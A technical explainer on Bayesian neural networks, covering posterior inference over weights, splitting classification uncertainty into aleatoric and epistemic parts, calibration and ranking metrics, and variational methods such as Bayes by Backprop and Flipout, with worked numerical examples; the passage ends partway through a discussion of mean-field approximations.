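# Bayesian neural networks: how they estimate parameters and uncertainty, what each method trades away, and the effect on safety-relevant classification

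## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does it compute?

A Bayesian neural network holds a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, whereas an ordinary network holds one fixed value for each. To make a prediction, it averages the outputs from different weight settings, counting each in proportion to its probability given the training data. The main reason to do this extra work is to better measure how far to trust a prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, whereas a model that reports high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the output. They are concerned with uses such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis.

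### The ordinary network

Suppose a classifier sorts images from a car's camera into "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road". The input x is a list of pixel values, which passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write this as

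h⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ holds the outputs of the layer below, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights for layer l, and φ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula doesn't ensure that the class with 0.67 is correct 67% of the time, even though the outputs look like probabilities of being right. Arbel and colleagues consider that interpretation statistically poorly founded.

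Training searches for one good setting of all the weights. A loss function measures how badly the network fits the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, summed over the examples. Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is all the weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss at the current weights and η is the step size. Large networks can fit the noise in their training data as well as the pattern, so engineers often use weight decay, which adds a penalty λ|w|² to the loss and pulls the weights towards zero. The trained network makes every prediction with the one setting it ends up with, as if that setting were certainly correct.

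### Bayes' rule for the weights

Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, set out the alternative: treat the network as a probability model, and use the training data to work out how plausible every weight setting is. Bayes' rule does this. With D for the training data,

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The term p(w) is the prior, the probability distribution assumed over the weights before any data arrive. Neal's example is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero for each weight, which makes large weights less plausible than small ones. The term p(D | w) is the likelihood: the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training set. If the examples are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual correct labels. On the left stands the posterior p(w | D), the distribution over the weights once the data have come in. The denominator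 p(D), which statisticians call the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior,

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

and it makes the posterior sum to one.

A high likelihood alone is a poor guide to what to believe. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) gives the example of ten dice that show nine ones and a six. If the dice are fair, the probability of this result is about 0.000017%. If every die lands on one 90% of the time and on six otherwise, the probability is a little over 38%. If nine of the dice always land on one and the tenth always lands on six, the result is certain, so this explanation has the highest likelihood. Few people would accept it after a single throw, and the prior represents that reluctance in the calculation.

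Ordinary training with weight decay is a search for the highest point of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The negative logarithm of the posterior is the sum of the negative log-likelihood, the negative log-prior and a constant. The negative log-likelihood is the classifier's usual loss. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, the negative log-prior equals |w|²/(2s²) up to a constant, which is weight decay with λ = 1/(2s²).

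A Bayesian network uses the whole posterior instead of its highest point. For a new input x\* and a possible label y\*, the posterior predictive distribution is

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, w) p(w | D) dw

Inside the integral, p(y\* | x\*, w) is the ordinary softmax output of a network with weights w, and the posterior p(w | D) determines how much that output contributes to the average. Charnock and colleagues show that the conventional prediction is a special case in which a spike at a single setting ŵ replaces the posterior. The integral then reduces to p(y\* | x\*, ŵ), which does not account for uncertainty about the weights.

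### An example by hand

The full calculation is short for a classifier with one weight, w, that has three possible values. The classifier takes a single number x and gives label 1 the probability σ(wx) = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), where σ is the logistic function, the two-class form of softmax. The weight can be 0, 1 or 3, each with prior probability 1/3. The training set contains two identical examples, each with input x = 1 and label 1.

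| Weight w | Probability of label 1 at x = 1 | Likelihood of both labels | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.536 |

The likelihood column is the square of the column before it, because the same label appears twice. Its entries add up to 1.692. Since the three priors are equal they cancel, and dividing each likelihood by 1.692 gives the posterior. The prediction for another input at x = 1 is then

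0.148 × 0.500 + 0.316 × 0.731 + 0.536 × 0.953 ≈ 0.82

The MAP estimate is w = 3, and a classifier that uses only that weight gives label 1 a probability of 95%. It therefore gives label 0 a probability of 5%, compared with 18% when predictions are averaged over the posterior. The two training examples favour the largest weight, but the smaller weights still have 46% of the posterior probability, which the single-weight classifier ignores.

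The gap matters more for inputs unlike the training data. At x = 3, the MAP classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.9999, and the average gives 0.91. As x grows further, the MAP output approaches certainty, while the average never passes 0.93. Arbel and colleagues describe the same problem in real networks that use the common ReLU non-linearity, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying an input to such a network by a large enough factor can push the confidence as high as one likes. In the example, the average stops at 0.93 only because the prior allowed w = 0, a weight that gives 0.5 for every input. Without that weight, the average would also approach certainty. Charnock and colleagues note more generally that nothing in the derivation guarantees large uncertainty far from the training data.

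### Why nobody computes it exactly

If each weight could take only three values, two weights would have nine possible settings and ten weights would have 59,049. The network in Neal's early experiments had two inputs, 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) and two outputs, which makes 82 weights including the constant terms. With three values each, those weights would have about 10³⁹ settings, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 4 × 10²² years to check them all. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, and each weight varies continuously.

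Drawing settings of w at random from the prior does not make the calculation practical, because almost all of them give useless networks and the few that fit the data occupy a tiny part of the space. Training avoids this problem because it uses only the slope of the loss at one point at a time, and p(D), which is the same for every w, does not affect that slope. Computing the average, however, requires finding where the good settings lie and how much probability each region holds.

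There are also many of those regions. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes w but not the function the network computes. Sixteen hidden units can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹³ ways, so under a prior that treats the units alike, each good setting has that many equally probable copies (fewer if some units are identical). Each cluster of good settings forms a mode, a separate peak of the posterior. The copies don't affect the predictions, since they all give the same output, but they make individual weights hard to interpret. A weight's average over the posterior mixes values that belong to different units, and a network built from such averages may not fit the data at all.

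Other modes of the posterior correspond to different functions that fit the training examples about equally well but disagree on new inputs. An approximation that covers only one mode misses this disagreement, and therefore misses part of the uncertainty that the method was supposed to capture.

### The first approximations

David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the early 1990s but handled the integral differently. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian, put error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and used the evidence to choose the strength of weight decay. In a companion paper, *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), he argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, and proposed a simple approximation that "moderates" the output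 of the most probable network. The drop from 0.95 to 0.82 in the three-weight example is a moderation of this kind.

Neal drew sample networks from the posterior with a simulation method borrowed from physics and averaged their predictions. He tested this on a simulated robot arm, using a network with 82 weights to predict the arm's position from two joint angles. There were 200 noisy training cases and 200 test cases. One run took 500,000 gradient evaluations over the full training set, or about four hours on his machine. The averaged prediction had a squared error of 0.00559 on the test set, slightly better than his best result from conventional training, and the method needed no separate validation data. The predictions also spread out for inputs outside the region of the training data. Results on a problem with two inputs give little indication of how the method would perform on images.

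The method became the subject of Neal's doctoral thesis at Toronto, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which he dates to 1994 and Gillis and Trappenberg cite as 1995. In a revised version, published by Springer under the same title, Neal (1996) claimed that Bayesian methods make complex networks usable on limited data without fear of overfitting.

### Two meanings of "parameter estimation"

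Statisticians use the word "parameter" for any unknown number in a model. This causes confusion with neural networks, because "parameter estimation" can mean two things. It can mean inferring the network's weights from the training data, as Bayes' rule does above. It can also mean using a trained network to estimate a quantity in the world, such as the mass of a galaxy cluster from a telescope image. In that case the parameter is the mass, and the weights are part of the tool used to estimate it.

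Researchers can check a network's uncertainty about a cluster's mass by simulating clusters of known mass and counting how often the network's interval contains the true value. They can't check a distribution over weights this way, because many different weight settings in a large network compute the same function, so there is no single true value to recover. A distribution over weights is useful only for the predictions it produces.

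Charnock and colleagues object to a common misuse of the term "Bayesian" that confuses a distribution over the target with a distribution over the weights. Some authors call a network Bayesian because it outputs a distribution over the target, such as a best estimate of the mass with a width. Such a network can still have fixed weights. Its output then describes the scatter of masses it associates with similar images, but doesn't account for the possibility that training on other data would have produced a different network with a different answer. Charnock and colleagues describe this output as a fitted distribution that approximates the target's true posterior to an unknown degree. A strictly Bayesian network has a distribution over the weights, and it may also predict a width for the target.

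### Noise and ignorance

The scatter in the target is called aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more of the same kind of data does not remove it. Someone who knows the exact probability of each face of a die still cannot predict the next roll. Uncertainty about the weights is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.

The three-weight classifier has both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose we observe label 1 at x = 1 ten times in a row instead of twice. The posterior probability of w = 3 rises from 0.54 to 0.93, so little doubt remains about which weight is right. The averaged prediction rises from 0.82 to 0.94, close to the 0.95 that w = 3 predicts alone. But if w = 3 is correct, about one input in twenty at x = 1 will still have label 0, however many examples we collect.

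Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation in the data can count as either kind, depending on the class of model and its inputs. For example, two objects that look identical in a blurred image may be easy to tell apart in a sharper one, so changing the camera can turn what had counted as noise into something the network can learn.

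## How is the uncertainty of a classification measured, and can its sources be separated?

A Bayesian classifier's averaged prediction is a list of class probabilities. The usual way to turn that list into a single number for uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

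### Splitting the entropy

Averaging the sampled networks' predictions discards information about how much they agree. Two weight settings drawn from the posterior might give opposite predictions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), or they might both give (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so its entropy is also the same.

Comparing the entropy of the average with the average of the entropies recovers the difference. For M sampled predictions p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ with average p̄,

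H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder I, the mutual information between the label and the weights, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Sampled predictions | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

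*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this separation to Depeweg and colleagues and explains the reasoning behind it. Fixing one weight setting removes all doubt about the weights, so any entropy left in that network's prediction must be aleatoric. The right setting is unknown, so the method averages this entropy over the posterior. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when all the sampled predictions agree. It equals both the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning the weights and the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights from seeing the label.

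The three-weight classifier from the previous section shows the split at work. At x = 1, where it has training data, the total is 0.478 nats, of which 0.389 is aleatoric and 0.089 epistemic. At x = 3, far from the data, the total falls to 0.300, but the epistemic part rises to 0.137. A user who looked only at the total would conclude that the classifier was on safer ground at x = 3. (For numerical outputs, the variance divides in a similar way.)

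### Scoring the probabilities

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a classifier's predicted probabilities without using the correct label. Judging how good those probabilities are requires test cases with known labels.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average over test cases of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The Brier score is the average of Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

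NLL and the Brier score differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the label at x = 3 turns out to be 0, the MAP version of the three-weight classifier, which gave that label a probability of about 0.0001, has an NLL of 9.0. The averaged version gave it 0.089 and has an NLL of 2.4. Their Brier scores are closer, at 2.0 and 1.7, because the Brier score cannot exceed 2. If the label is 1 instead, averaging raises the NLL by 0.09 nats. The averaged classifier therefore has the lower mean NLL if label 0 appears in more than about 1.4% of cases at x = 3.

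Scoring rules also explain where entropy comes from. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under their own beliefs. This expected loss is the entropy when the loss is the NLL, and the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error. People who face different decisions may therefore have good reason to use different measures.

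### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, describe the procedure. It sorts the predictions into equally wide bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

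ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, and makes 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions at 0.81, of which 91 are correct, and 100 at 0.89, of which 79 are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). Yet confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points in each group, and the classifier is right more often when it is less confident. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but each would hold fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy would be noisier.

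A perfectly calibrated classifier can also be useless. If one patient in ten has a disease, a program that gives every patient a 90% probability of being healthy has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish the sick from the healthy. Its NLL reflects this failure, at 0.325 nats per patient compared with zero for a program that is certain and correct about every patient.

ECE does not test the epistemic part either, because it is calculated only from the averaged prediction, which can be right on the whole while the spread around it is far too narrow. Ries and colleagues simulated two-class data from a known distribution, so they could check the networks' intervals for the class probability against the true value. Deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starts, had an ECE comparable to that of a Bayesian network sampled from its posterior, but the ensembles'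 90% intervals contained the true probability much less than 90% of the time.

### Ranking cases by uncertainty

Some uses only require ranking cases from most to least certain. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the quality of this ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test whether uncertainty can detect unfamiliar inputs, researchers compute AUROC with unfamiliar and familiar inputs in place of errors and correct answers.

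Suppose a classifier classifies five cases with uncertainties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets the cases at 0.3 and 0.6 wrong. Pairing each of the two errors with each of the three correct answers gives six pairs. The error has the higher uncertainty in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A related curve plots the error rate against the share of cases the classifier answers as it withholds its most uncertain answers. Here the error rate is 40% when the classifier answers every case and 25% when it withholds the most uncertain one. Withholding two raises the error rate to 33%, because the second answer was correct, and withholding three lowers it to zero. Halving every uncertainty value changes neither this curve nor the AUROC, because both depend only on the order of the values.

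These scores can favour different methods. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested eighteen of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores using held-out data, was no better than the ordinary network at ranking errors but had a much lower ECE. Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities directly, ranked errors best, but they were less accurate and lost their advantage when scored by accuracy on the answered cases. On nine of thirteen tasks, the order of the methods differed substantially between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so results on small images were a poor guide to results on large ones.

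### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

All of these scores apply to a single uncertainty value, whatever its source. Researchers disagree about whether the entropy split correctly identifies the source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the need to distinguish between sources to practical applications and their safety requirements, which ordinary probabilistic predictions were not designed to meet.

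Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. They consider a learner who is unsure of the probability θ that a label is positive, and measure entropy in bits, so the maximum is 1. If the learner considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, the epistemic part (the mutual information) is only 0.28 and the aleatoric part is 0.72. If the learner knows that θ is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds, the epistemic part rises to 1, the maximum, even though this learner knows more. The epistemic part also changes when a belief shifts without changing width. It is 0.04 for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 for one between 0.45 and 0.85.

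Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses. Its defenders can reply that conflict is what they want to measure. One positive label moves the undecided learner's prediction from 1/2 to 2/3, but moves the learner torn between 0 and 1 to certainty. Mutual information is high where a learner would learn the most from the next label. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review by Kirchhof and colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, treats these positions as two schools of thought with equally good justifications. One counts the models that remain plausible, and the other measures how much those models disagree. The review adds a third school, which defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data and need not agree with either of the others in this example. The example shows that mutual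 information does not measure ignorance in every sense, but it can still be used to measure disagreement.

The objection to adding the two parts together is harder to answer. Before any data arrive, a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the epistemic and aleatoric parts sum to the total, and all three use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, however noisy the labels are. In practice, the aleatoric estimate is an average over weight settings that no data yet support, so the learner's lack of knowledge distorts it.

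Wimmer and colleagues tested for this effect in ensembles of ten networks and in Laplace approximations, which fit a Gaussian around one trained network. They trained both on increasing shares of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In three of the four combinations, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added data, although the noise in the images had not changed. They also trained classifiers on rectangles and tested them on irregular polygons. The Laplace approximation attributed almost all the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while both parts rose in the ensemble. Total uncertainty changed more or less as expected in all these experiments.

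Another test by Wimmer and colleagues is less damaging. They shrank the images to three pixels by three and expected both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates to rise. The aleatoric estimate rose, but in most cases the epistemic one barely moved. This mostly aleatoric response is defensible, because shrinking an image destroys information that more images of that size would not restore.

### Are the two estimates distinct in practice?

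If the estimates separate the two sources of uncertainty, ambiguous but familiar images should have high aleatoric and low epistemic estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this with the twelve methods in their benchmark that produce a distribution over predictions. They computed the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

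Some of this correlation comes from the data, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and a network has less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, although they used a different decomposition formula. The rest plausibly arises because, according to the ICLR Blogposts review, class probabilities become flatter on unfamiliar inputs. This raises the mean entropy and makes the supposedly aleatoric estimate a good detector of unfamiliarity.

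The Mahalanobis method and the plain entropy of an ordinary network gave uncertainty estimates that were only weakly correlated (0.15). The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the clusters of training images. It was the best detector of corrupted photographs in the benchmark, and its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. However, its training used corruptions of the same severity as the test, which gave it an advantage, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. These results show that separate signals exist on ImageNet, but not that this detector would find other kinds of unfamiliar input.

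When the entropy split fails, the approximations to the posterior may be at fault rather than the formula. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) offers some support for this. In its two-class toy problem, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method that Neal applied to neural networks, best separated regions where the classes overlap from regions without data. That problem is much simpler than ImageNet, though, and better sampling would not answer the objection to additivity. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark's networks were trained on plenty of data, so they may have had little epistemic uncertainty left. But when Mucsányi and colleagues artificially increased it, the correlations did not fall much.

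### Reducible by which data?

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the problem starts with the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", each of which is used for several different quantities. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain after infinite training data, the noise in the process that generates the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, and the mean entropy of the current samples. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ. Researchers have also used "epistemic" for measures of density, information and variance.

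One proposal defines the reducible part as the expected fall in uncertainty from further data, given a specified loss, learning method and way of collecting the data. Under this definition, mutual information is only an estimate of that fall, and can be a poor one. In the three-weight classifier at x = 1, mutual information is 0.089 nats. If the true weight is 3, unlimited data would lower the entropy by 0.287 nats. If the true weight is 0, unlimited data would raise it by 0.215 nats, because the classifier would learn that both labels are equally likely. The 0.089 is an average over the classifier's current posterior over the weights, and matches none of the possible outcomes.

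Bickford Smith and colleagues found errors of this kind in simple models that allow exact calculation, particularly after few observations. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much information the next observation would give about the model's weights. They suggest that this explains why choosing new training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing by total entropy, even in settings where total entropy better predicted the long-run fall in uncertainty.

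Whether more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on how the data are collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions and a hidden fair bit. In the first region, labels are coin flips independent of the bit. In the second, the label equals the bit. All the training data come from the first region. The mutual-information measure gives an epistemic uncertainty of ln 2 for the second region, which no amount of data from the first region will lower but a single example from the second reduces to zero. The standard measure therefore contradicts the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove.

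Young accepts that the definition is consistent if "reducible" means reducible by some data from some source, but points out that practical systems are built on the assumption that more data will be of the same kind. He divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires a different source. The construction is artificial, but a milder version is easy to imagine. If one image in 10,000 shows the conditions that matter, a random training set of 5,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing none.

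Young also argues that disagreement in an ensemble reflects the training procedure more than the epistemic term. In one idealised regime, where training leads every network to the same prediction, the disagreement falls to zero although the true epistemic term stays positive. In another, where the networks fit a fixed data set exactly, the disagreement equals noise left over from the random starting weights, and the engineer sets the scale of that noise. Real ensembles lie somewhere between these regimes, so the proofs give reason for caution but don't measure how wrong any particular ensemble is.

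The dispute is still open. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a 2026 paper whose title calls the distinction "meaningful and indispensable" and another whose title calls epistemic estimation methods "fundamentally incomplete". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) takes a position between them, that the distinction is unambiguous only within a stated model. This is close to Gillis and Trappenberg's view that the distinction is a convention. A convention can still be useful if engineers state the model and data they have in mind.

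### Which uses need the split?

Choosing which examples to label next depends most directly on separating the sources of uncertainty. If every sampled network predicts (0.5, 0.5) for an image, paying an expert to label it provides little information about the weights. A label for an image on which the networks disagree provides more, because it fits some weight settings better than others. Only the ranking of candidates matters here, so an inaccurate estimate of the mutual information can still be useful.

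Detecting unfamiliar inputs also requires a signal that stays low for familiar but ambiguous cases, though this signal does not have to come from the entropy formula. In the ImageNet benchmark, another summary of the sampled predictions often worked better for this task than any measure of their disagreement. A detector built specifically for the task outperformed all of these summaries at the corruption level it was trained for.

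An engineer trying to improve a classifier must choose between collecting more examples and measuring something new. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring something new can reduce the aleatoric part. The entropy split gives some indication of which remedy to try, but Young's construction shows that the engineer cannot tell from a high epistemic value whether more of the same data would help.

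Deciding when to withhold a doubtful answer usually does not require separating the sources of uncertainty. A wrong diagnosis does the same harm whether the scan was blurred or the disease was missing from the training data, so the decision depends on the total chance of error. The total entropy of the prediction estimates this chance poorly when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, and networks can assign high probability to the wrong class when an input is far from their training data. Some recent systems therefore withhold the answer if either the input's distance from the training data or the entropy of the prediction is too high.

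## How do variational inference and dropout estimate the weights?

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) that is easy to sample. It searches a chosen family of such distributions for the member closest to the posterior, which replaces an intractable integral with an optimisation much like ordinary training. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the family may contain no good approximation, or the search may fail to pick one that it does contain.

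### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w)] dw

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Measuring the divergence from q to the posterior seems to require the posterior itself. Bayes' rule gets around this, because it gives ln p(w | D) as ln p(D | w) + ln p(w) − ln p(D). Substituting this into the divergence and rearranging gives

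ln p(D) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The first two terms on the right make up the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The last term is never negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed ln p(D), the logarithm of the evidence. The evidence doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount. Computing the ELBO never requires p(D).

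The first term of the ELBO measures how well networks drawn from q fit the training data. The second subtracts the distance between q and the prior, which discourages q from moving further than the data justify. The three-weight classifier from the first section, with its two training examples, shows the trade-off (all values in nats):

| Choice of q | Fit to the data | Distance from the prior | ELBO |
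|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (1/3 on each weight) | −0.703 | 0 | −0.703 |
| Certainty that w = 3 | −0.097 | 1.099 | −1.196 |
| The exact posterior | −0.455 | 0.118 | −0.573 |

A distribution that puts all its probability on the best-fitting weight fits the data best but has the lowest ELBO. The exact posterior has the highest ELBO, −0.573, which equals ln p(D) for this classifier.

### One training step of Bayes by Backprop

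Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, turned this into a training algorithm called Bayes by Backprop. It gives every weight its own Gaussian with mean μ and width σ (here the standard deviation, no longer the logistic function). To keep the width positive, the algorithm stores a number ρ and computes σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)). One step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
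2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Compute the slope of this quantity with respect to every μ and ρ, and move each a small step downhill.

The second line puts all the randomness in ε, which doesn't depend on μ or ρ, so ordinary calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to both. Most of this calculation is standard backpropagation, which computes a network's slopes layer by layer. The algorithm then scales the result by ε and reuses it for the widths.

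Suppose the weight of the small classifier can take any value and has a standard Gaussian prior. Training starts at μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0, so σ = 0.693, with a step size of 0.1. If ε = 1, the sampled weight is 1.19, the slope for μ is 0.73, and μ falls to 0.43. If ε = −1, the sampled weight is −0.19, the slope is −1.29, and μ rises to 0.63. The exact slope, averaged over every ε, is −0.28, so μ should rise. Drawing ε = 1 moves μ in the wrong direction, and training succeeds only because such errors average out over many steps.

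When a network trains on small batches of a large data set, each batch should include only a share of the distance from the prior, or training would count the prior once per batch. With M batches, the simplest share is 1/M. Blundell and colleagues had good results with shares that halve from each batch to the next, so that the prior matters most at the start of each pass through the data. Estimating the distance by sampling instead of using a formula also let them choose an unusual prior, a mixture of a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. Adjusting the prior's settings during training gave worse results. Because the prior has far fewer settings than the network, it quickly fitted the poor initial weights and then kept the network's weights near them.

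Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters to train, since each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation. Gillis and Trappenberg say it also adds significant overhead in training and prediction, because each prediction averages over several draws of the weights.

### Flipout

The slopes are noisier than they need to be because all the examples in a batch usually share one ε. A network has far more weights than units, so storing a separate perturbation of every weight for every example would take too much memory. Sharing a perturbation tends to push the examples' errors in the same direction, so a larger batch does little to cancel them.

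Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a cheap substitute for separate perturbations. Their method draws one table of perturbations ΔW for the batch and gives each example n its own pattern of signs:

ΔWₙ = ΔW ∘ rₙsₙᵀ

Here rₙ and sₙ are lists of random +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but needs only 2,000 random signs per example. The perturbations must be independent across weights and symmetric around zero, so that flipping their signs doesn't change their distribution and the average slope stays correct. In the one-weight example, the draws ε = 1 and ε = −1 give an average slope of −0.28, the exact value to two decimals. Flipout doesn't always pair opposite draws, but its random signs make the errors uncorrelated enough to cancel.

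For a batch of N examples, Wen and colleagues derive the variance of the averaged slope:

- shared perturbation: α/N + (β + γ)(N − 1)/N
- Flipout: α/N + γ(N − 1)/N

α is the variance for a single example, β comes from sharing the signs, and γ comes from sharing the underlying table. In every network they measured, α was much larger than β, and β much larger than γ. If the three were 100, 1 and 0.01, a batch of 1,000 would have a variance of 1.11 with a shared perturbation and 0.11 with Flipout, compared with 0.10 for fully separate perturbations. Each update costs about twice as much, because every layer needs a second matrix multiplication. Flipout makes the search less noisy, but q still belongs to the same family.

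### What independent weights cannot represent

Bayes by Backprop treats all weights as independent under q, which is called the mean-field approximation. Allowing every pair of weights to be correlated soon becomes impractical. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights, so a Gaussian with all those correlations needs about 50 million covariances in addition to the means and variances.

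A model with two weights shows what an approximation loses by treating them as independent. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1.9. Every training input is a multiple of (1, −1), so the data constrain w₁ − w₂ but not w₁ + w₂. Suppose the data reduce the variance of the difference from 3.8 to 0.2. The variance of the sum stays at 3.8. In the exact posterior, each weight then has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

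Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian over two weights, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The independent Gaussian with the smallest KL(q ‖ posterior) has variances equal to the reciprocals of the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. Each is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the variance one weight would have if the other were known.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Best independent Gaussian |
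|---|---|---|
| each weight | 1 | 0.19 |
| w₁ + w₂, the output at (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| w₁ − w₂, the output at (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |

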